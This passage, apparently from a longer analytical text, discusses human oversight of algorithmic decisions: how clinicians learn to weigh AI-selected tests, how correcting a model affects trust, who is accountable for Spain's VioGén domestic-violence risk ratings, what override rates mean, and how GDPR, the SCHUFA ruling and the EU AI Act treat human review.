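
So people who never see outcomes don't always follow a model's output. These officers were experienced, had the whole application to read, and were given a score from 1 to 10 rather than an assistant that argued back, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments. But nobody can calculate a reliance loss or a discrimination loss, because there is no agreed measure of a good admission. The experiment also varied the scores, so it can't show how officers would have responded to a statement of the model's confidence.

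### Teaching people can cost accuracy at first

A designer who expects people to learn must also decide whether to show them evidence that is useful only once they know how to interpret it. They may have to misread it for a while first. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, study this choice with a model in which an algorithm selects which test results a doctor sees and the doctor makes the prediction.

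Each test has a true weight, a, which measures how much its result matters, and the doctor gives it a weight of h. If the tests are unrelated and on the same scale, the doctor's average squared error is:

error = sum of (a − h)² for the tests shown + sum of a² for the tests left out

Showing a test therefore helps immediately only if the doctor's error about its weight is smaller than the weight itself. In the paper's example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor gives them weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, so the doctor misjudges the most useful test the most. The example assumes that the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once.

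| Tests shown | Error, first patient | Error, each later patient | Total for three patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 | 0.2525 |
| Only the second and third | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.2725 |

Showing the doctor the first test is better than hiding it if there will be at least three patients. If later patients count for less, teaching the doctor is worthwhile in this example only if each patient counts more than 64% as much as the one before. An algorithm optimized only for today's patient would always hide the first test, even though it is the best one, so the doctor would never learn to use it.

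All this assumes that experience corrects the doctor's beliefs. If the doctor never found out what was wrong with the patients, he or she would have nothing to learn from, and showing all three tests would produce an error of 0.2525 every time. Hiding the most informative test would then be the better policy permanently. A designer who plans for people to learn by using a model should therefore first make sure that they will see the outcomes.

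Noti and colleagues proved that showing the same set of tests every time can be the best policy when the tests are unrelated. Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, show that this no longer holds when test results are related, as they usually are in medicine. A doctor who sees only one of two related results will infer something about the other, and can give it the wrong weight. The best policy is then to vary the tests at first, so that the doctor learns how much weight to give each, and later to show the same set every time.

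In their simplest case there are two equally useful tests, and the doctor can see only one per patient. The algorithm should alternate between them if their correlation is above:

√[(1 − δ) / (1 − δ/α²)]

Here δ is how much each patient counts relative to the one before, and the doctor's error about a test's weight is divided by α each time the doctor uses that test. If δ is 0.99 and the error halves with each use, the threshold is about 0.12, so even a weak correlation makes variety worthwhile. If δ is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.36. The doctor in this model sees the true answer after every case.

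When outcomes take years to arrive, a hospital could have its staff practise on finished cases. A radiologist could read old mammograms with the model's scores beside them and find out immediately which ones showed cancer. That would provide the quick, clear feedback that helped Jones and colleagues' participants, and a few hundred cases might be enough to show which kinds of image the model handles badly. A bank would find this harder, because its finished cases include no repayments from people it refused. Its staff could learn only when to distrust the model's approvals.

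### Does correcting a model change how far people trust it?

Asking people to correct a model gives developers data for retraining, but may also change what people think of the model. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had 153 people review 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand, with mistakes in 18 of the photographs. One group only said whether each photograph was marked correctly. The other group also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing that the system would learn from their corrections.

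The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%. The researchers had expected people to trust a system more if it improved after their corrections. They suggest that fixing a mistake takes more effort than noticing one, so people who fix mistakes remember them better.

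Only one of the two groups made corrections, and only that group believed the system was learning. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), by the same researchers, separated these two differences by using four groups, with 107 people in total, and keeping the system's accuracy at 80%. Believing the system was learning made no detectable difference. People who made corrections were more inclined to think the system had got worse over time, but their trust and their estimates of its accuracy were not significantly lower.

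The paper's abstract reports that corrections lowered trust, but this experiment's results don't support that. The experiment was smaller than the first and reused some of its data, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding either. The difference in estimated accuracy was close to statistically significant, and might have been significant in a larger study.

The 2026 paper also describes two experiments with a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. People could change which words it highlighted as most relevant, though relevance is partly a matter of opinion. In these experiments, giving more detailed feedback didn't lower trust or perceived accuracy. Participants thought this system was improving, while those in the face experiment thought theirs was getting worse, although neither system had changed.

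The participants misjudged the trend even though they could check every answer themselves, since anyone can see whether a box contains a face. Showing a running count of the model's right and wrong answers on the screen might help, at least in work where somebody can establish the right answers.

Corrections seem to have the opposite effect when people choose to make them. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people were much more willing to use a model's forecasts if they could adjust them. They were changing uncertain forecasts as they saw fit, whereas the people in the face experiments had to correct obvious mistakes. Honeycutt and colleagues also measured trust with questionnaires and did not test whether people then followed the system less. What people say about a system can differ from how they use it, as it did for the students who took an assistant's advice and then rated it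 unreliable.

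## Who is answerable for the decision?

When a decision turns out badly, people may ask who caused the error, who could have prevented it and who should be held to account. The answers can differ. A developer may have given an important fact too little weight, a reviewer may have had ten minutes to notice the error, and a court may order the reviewer's employer to pay. Answering each question separately requires records made at the time, and often the outcomes of many similar cases.

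Spain has had to deal with all three questions because of VioGén, a system police use to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form, and the software calculates a risk level that determines how much protection the police provide. The police had made more than 7.1 million of these assessments by January 2025, according to the Interior Ministry's current protocol for using the system, *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025).

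### One woman rated low risk

In 2022 a police officer in Madrid answered 35 yes-or-no questions about Lobna Hemid's case, such as whether a weapon was involved. The VioGén algorithm rated her risk as low. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the police accepted the rating and she went home with no further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody, was released the next day, and killed her seven weeks later.

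The rating looks like an error, but it could have come about in several ways, and an investigator would need different evidence for each.

| Possible explanation | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The answers on the form were wrong or incomplete | A recording or notes of the interview |
| The formula gave the answers too little weight | The formula, and outcomes for many women with similar answers |
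| The danger really was small, but the unlikely happened | Outcomes for many women with similar answers |
| The officer knew of a danger that the form didn't cover | A note of what the officer knew, written before the killing |

The first explanation is common enough to take seriously. Sanz Gallardo (2026) points out in *AI that suggests solutions* that women often hold back important facts from the police because they are afraid, depend on the man for money or worry about their immigration status. Outsiders can't easily check the second explanation. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), the psychologist in charge of VioGén told the group that the system gives more weight to answers linked with reoffending, but declined to disclose the formula.

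The third explanation is uncomfortable, but one death can't rule it out. Sanz Gallardo cites a finding, based on data published by the *New York Times*, that 55 of 247 women murdered after a police assessment (22%) had a rating of low or negligible risk. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 85% of women with active cases in November 2024 had ratings that indicated little risk. If that share was typical, women with higher ratings were about 20 times as likely to be murdered as women with low ones. The two figures cover different periods, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the ratings do separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones.

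If we ask who could have prevented the killing, we have to consider more people. The officer could have raised the rating, the ministry could have designed a better form, and the authorities could have kept the husband in custody for longer. To judge the officer fairly, we would need to know what an attentive officer could have noticed that night and how much difference a higher rating makes. The outcomes of individual cases can't settle the second question. An attack can show that an officer was wrong not to raise a rating, but if the officer had raised it and no attack had followed, nobody could have said whether the extra protection had saved Hemid or had been unnecessary.

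In an earlier case, on 30 September 2020, Spain's Audiencia Nacional, a national court, found the Interior Ministry liable for the poor protection that the Civil Guard had given to a woman who reported her husband. Legal scholars give different accounts of the mistake. According to del Pozo Pérez (2023), the algorithm rated the risk as low, and the officers then reduced it to "not appreciated" without making further inquiries. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, says the ministry had to pay compensation for a calculation error, which seems to place the mistake in the assessment itself rather than in the officers' override. Magro Servet (2021), in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, describes the case as one of state liability for poor control of the risk assessment, which could cover either mistake.

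Holding the state liable helps the people harmed, because they can claim without first proving whether an officer or a formula was at fault. It is less useful for preventing the next error, because a ministry that only knows it has to pay doesn't know whether to retrain its officers or change its software.

### Blame for the nearest person

The Spanish court held an institution liable, but blame often falls on the person closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

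Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

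The operators made mistakes, as Elish acknowledges. But other people had designed the control room that misled them, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Someone who looked only at the last few actions before the meltdown would miss what the designers and managers did.

A police officer who accepts a low rating is in a similar position if the form leaves out the crucial question and ten more women are waiting. Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents, so it can't show how often people take the blame for systems they barely control. But it does suggest that, for each thing an officer is blamed for, an investigator can check whether the officer had the information to see the problem and the power to act on it.

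In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and found two flaws. The first is that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. The second is that, as a result, the policies make unreliable tools look acceptable without fixing them, because an agency can answer objections by promising that a person will check every result. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

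Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

The first flaw is probably overstated as a general rule. The Allegheny hotline workers caught many faulty scores, though most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied made matters worse by overriding the predictions. Since oversight works in some places and fails in others, Green's demand for evidence about each system seems right. But while an agency collects that evidence, its staff will go on deciding without the tool, and if their unaided decisions are worse, the delay will harm people.

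Wilson and colleagues define *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, as an organisation's use of language about human involvement to make its system look as good as possible. They suggest asking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for that effect. If no effect is evident, they say, the organisation's description is likely to be humanwashing.

The question is a good one, but the answer can mislead, because someone who checks an excellent model may seldom need to change anything and so will have little visible effect. Wilson and colleagues make an argument about language and present no new data on how reviewers behave. They propose surveying how often staff override AI systems and observing their everyday work, which would help to distinguish idle reviewers from those who have little to correct.

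### What a responsible person makes possible

Besides accuracy, one reason to put a person in charge is that someone responsible for a decision can explain it, hear an appeal and make an exception. A woman might tell an officer that her husband has just found out where her sister lives. If the form has no question about that, the software can't take it into account, but the officer can. The Spanish protocol lets officers raise a rating because of private information like this, meaning signs that the form's indicators don't cover.

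Green also sees a case for human discretion. In court, discretion is close to a requirement, since judges have to reach their own decisions and give reasons for them. Sanz Gallardo argues that judges can do this only if they can understand and question the information they receive. In Spain, the police report sent to the judge includes the answers on the form as well as the rating. A judge can see that an officer answered "don't know" to several questions, but can't work out how much those answers affected the rating without knowing the formula.

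So the defence of human responsibility depends on the person having time to look at the case, some information besides the score, and permission to depart from it. They also need to be able to give a real reason for the decision, because citing the software's low score doesn't answer a woman who says the software is wrong.

An appeal also has to reach someone who will look at the case afresh. Suppose 100 women challenge their low ratings and 20 are right. If the person hearing the appeals sees the same ratings and upholds 95% of them regardless of the facts, on average only one of the 20 will get a correction, though the agency could still truthfully say that everyone had a right to appeal to a person.

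Access to human judgment may also be unequal. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways of handling predictions that a model is unsure about. The system can hide them, so that the person decides alone, or show them with a warning. It could identify them by their *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the model's probability for one of two answers. H is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the model is certain. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would treat any p between about 32% and 68% as uncertain.

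Models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their training data. Suppose a model is uncertain about 10% of a bank's majority applicants and 30% of its minority applicants. If the system hides uncertain predictions, minority applicants are three times as likely to depend on a loan officer's unaided judgment, with longer waits and more variation between officers. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination in the UK. They think showing uncertain predictions with a warning carries less legal risk, because every decision-maker still sees a prediction, but they are unsure whether warnings lead to better decisions. An unaided officer can't predict the future any better than the model can, so sending an applicant to a human doesn't guarantee a fairer result.

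### What a 5% override rate means

One would expect a real review to change some predictions. Eticas, which audits algorithms, conducted an external audit of VioGén without access to the system's code or data. *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) reports that officers leave the system's ratings unchanged 95% of the time. Eticas concludes that officers are handing their judgment over to the system.

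The 95% figure has weaker support than its frequent repetition suggests. Eticas took it from a 2014 thesis, and AlgorithmWatch also attributes it to a 2014 study. Sanz Gallardo repeats it in 2026 and credits the Eticas audit. The *New York Times* also found that police accepted about 95% of scores, according to The Star, though that may not be a separate measurement. Eticas gives the figure in two forms, as 95% of ratings and as 95% of officers. These are different claims. If every officer changed one rating in 20, 95% of ratings would be unchanged, but no officer would have accepted them all.

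The system has also changed since 2014. Spain introduced a new version, VioGén-2, in October 2024, and the new protocol took effect in mid-2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy. The protocol has no "not appreciated" level, and officers can now raise a rating but not lower it. We can't infer how officers use the new version from an old override rate that may have included changes in both directions.

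Even a current and accurate figure of 95% would be hard to interpret, because officers can agree with the software without deferring to it. If the software gives 85% of women low ratings, an officer who ignored it and gave low ratings to a random 85% would still agree with it 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15², counting all the higher levels as one). An officer who carefully considered the same facts as the software would agree more often.

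In the Dane County bail trial, judges' decisions agreed with the risk assessment in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and in 69.9% when they didn't. To interpret the Spanish figure, we would need to know how often officers would have chosen the same rating without the software.

The override rate also doesn't show which ratings people change. Suppose two police stations each handle 1,000 cases, and 60 ratings at each station are too low.

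| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings raised | 50 | 50 |
| Of those, ratings that were too low | 45 | 3 |
| Low ratings left uncorrected | 15 | 57 |

Both stations have an override rate of 5%. Officers at station A find three-quarters of the errors, while those at station B do about as well as if they chose at random. A third station that changed no ratings would look worse than station B but protect almost as many of the women whose ratings were too low.

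High override rates are no more reassuring than low ones. Virginia's judges often departed from the risk score, and some of their departures disadvantaged black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that there is little evidence on when judges' overrides improve decisions. A rule requiring a minimum number of overrides would be easy to satisfy and might make matters worse.

An agency can learn more by having officers in a random sample of cases record their own rating before they see the software's. Suppose their initial rating differs from the software's in 15% of cases, but their final rating differs in only 5%. They have then given way in two-thirds of their disagreements. This measures the software's influence, but the agency would still need outcomes to find out whether giving way was wise.

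It could also test officers on closed cases in which it had deliberately changed some of the ratings. If they noticed 16 of 20 false ratings, their review would be more than a formality. The result would probably be an upper limit on what they notice in ordinary work, because officers might be more alert during an exercise than at the end of a night shift. The software fault at the Allegheny hotline accidentally provided a similar test.

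The effort of disagreeing also affects how often staff do it. If software asks for a reason only when staff reject its advice, disagreeing takes several minutes, while agreeing takes one click. The hotline's rule about supervisors' approval put a similar burden on disagreement. Asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances too would make the burden more equal and show the agency why staff agree with the model, as well as why they disagree. Workload probably matters too. Eticas cites Estévez Mendoza's suggestion that officers become less willing to question VioGén as their caseload grows.

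### How fear of blame affects overrides

People who expect to answer for a decision may choose the one that is easiest to defend. Suppose the software gives a woman a low rating, but the officer thinks there is a probability p that she will be attacked without more protection. Let M be the blame the officer expects for missing a real danger, and F the blame for raising the rating unnecessarily. If protection always works, an officer who wants to minimise blame will raise the rating when:

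p > F / (F + M)

If M is 90 and F is 10, the officer will raise the rating when the chance of an attack is above 10%. If being able to say "I followed the system" reduces M to 40, the threshold rises to 10/50, or 20%. Women with a risk between 10% and 20% would then lose protection that the same officer would have given them without the software, even though the officer's opinion of the danger hasn't changed.

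Blame can also have the opposite effect. If officers expect severe punishment for any attack that follows a low rating, they may raise almost every rating, leaving patrols spread too thinly to protect the women in most danger. In Virginia, by contrast, low scores seem to have protected judges from blame, and that protection may have spared some offenders unnecessary imprisonment.

Spain's new protocol no longer lets officers lower a rating, so they can't repeat the step that del Pozo Pérez describes in the 2020 case. This protects women from careless reductions, but an officer with good reason to think a rating is too high must wait for a reassessment before moving the resources elsewhere.

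The protocol relies on the officer's judgment and later checks to catch the opposite mistake, a rating that is too low. After the first reassessment, a woman with a low rating and no court measures in force may wait up to 90 days for the next one, and Hemid died after seven weeks.

### When a score is legally the decision

The law often protects people more from a computer's decision than from a person's. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. This right has exceptions, such as when the person has consented, but the person can then usually contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

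The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer, because the article does not cover decisions in which a person has a real part. Wilson and colleagues expect that it will not cover most AI systems. A Spanish law of 2015 has a similar gap. It requires public bodies to arrange supervision, including audits, of automated decisions, but Eticas points out that it applies only if no human takes part. The requirement does not cover VioGén because an officer confirms each rating, however rarely the officer changes one.

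Green discusses official guidance under which a decision still counts as solely automated if the human reviewer always agrees with the algorithm. An organisation could get round this by having staff change a few decisions now and then.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her credit score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. This closed part of a gap in accountability. Without the ruling, the woman might have had no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the lender would not have been able to.

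The court didn't say how strong the influence has to be, and an overall override rate would be a poor measure of it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have bad scores and the lender refuses 98 of them. It also refuses 300 of the 900 with good scores, for other reasons. The lender has overridden the score in 2 + 300 = 302 cases, or about 30%, which makes it look fairly independent. But an applicant with a bad score has a 98% chance of refusal. The German court that referred the case had found that a bad score almost always led to refusal.

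The EU's AI Act regulates the review itself. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role, even if a person made the final decision.

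These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The EU amended the Act that year, and it will now take full effect in 2028.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which describes VioGén well. But VioGén may not count as AI under the Act. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a report by legal scholars and statisticians, argues that the Act covers only systems that can adapt after they go into use. VioGén's formula stays fixed until somebody changes it. On this reading, a model would be exempt from the oversight duties because it never learns from its results. The reading is open to doubt, because the Act's definition says only that a system "may" adapt.

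Even where the Act applies, it doesn't guarantee the records needed to work out who was responsible. Organisations must keep the automatic logs of a high-risk system for at least six months, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to find out whether an override was right. A hospital that kept its logs for only six months would delete the predictions long before it could learn whether its radiologists had been right to reject an alert, as researchers did in the German breast-screening study.
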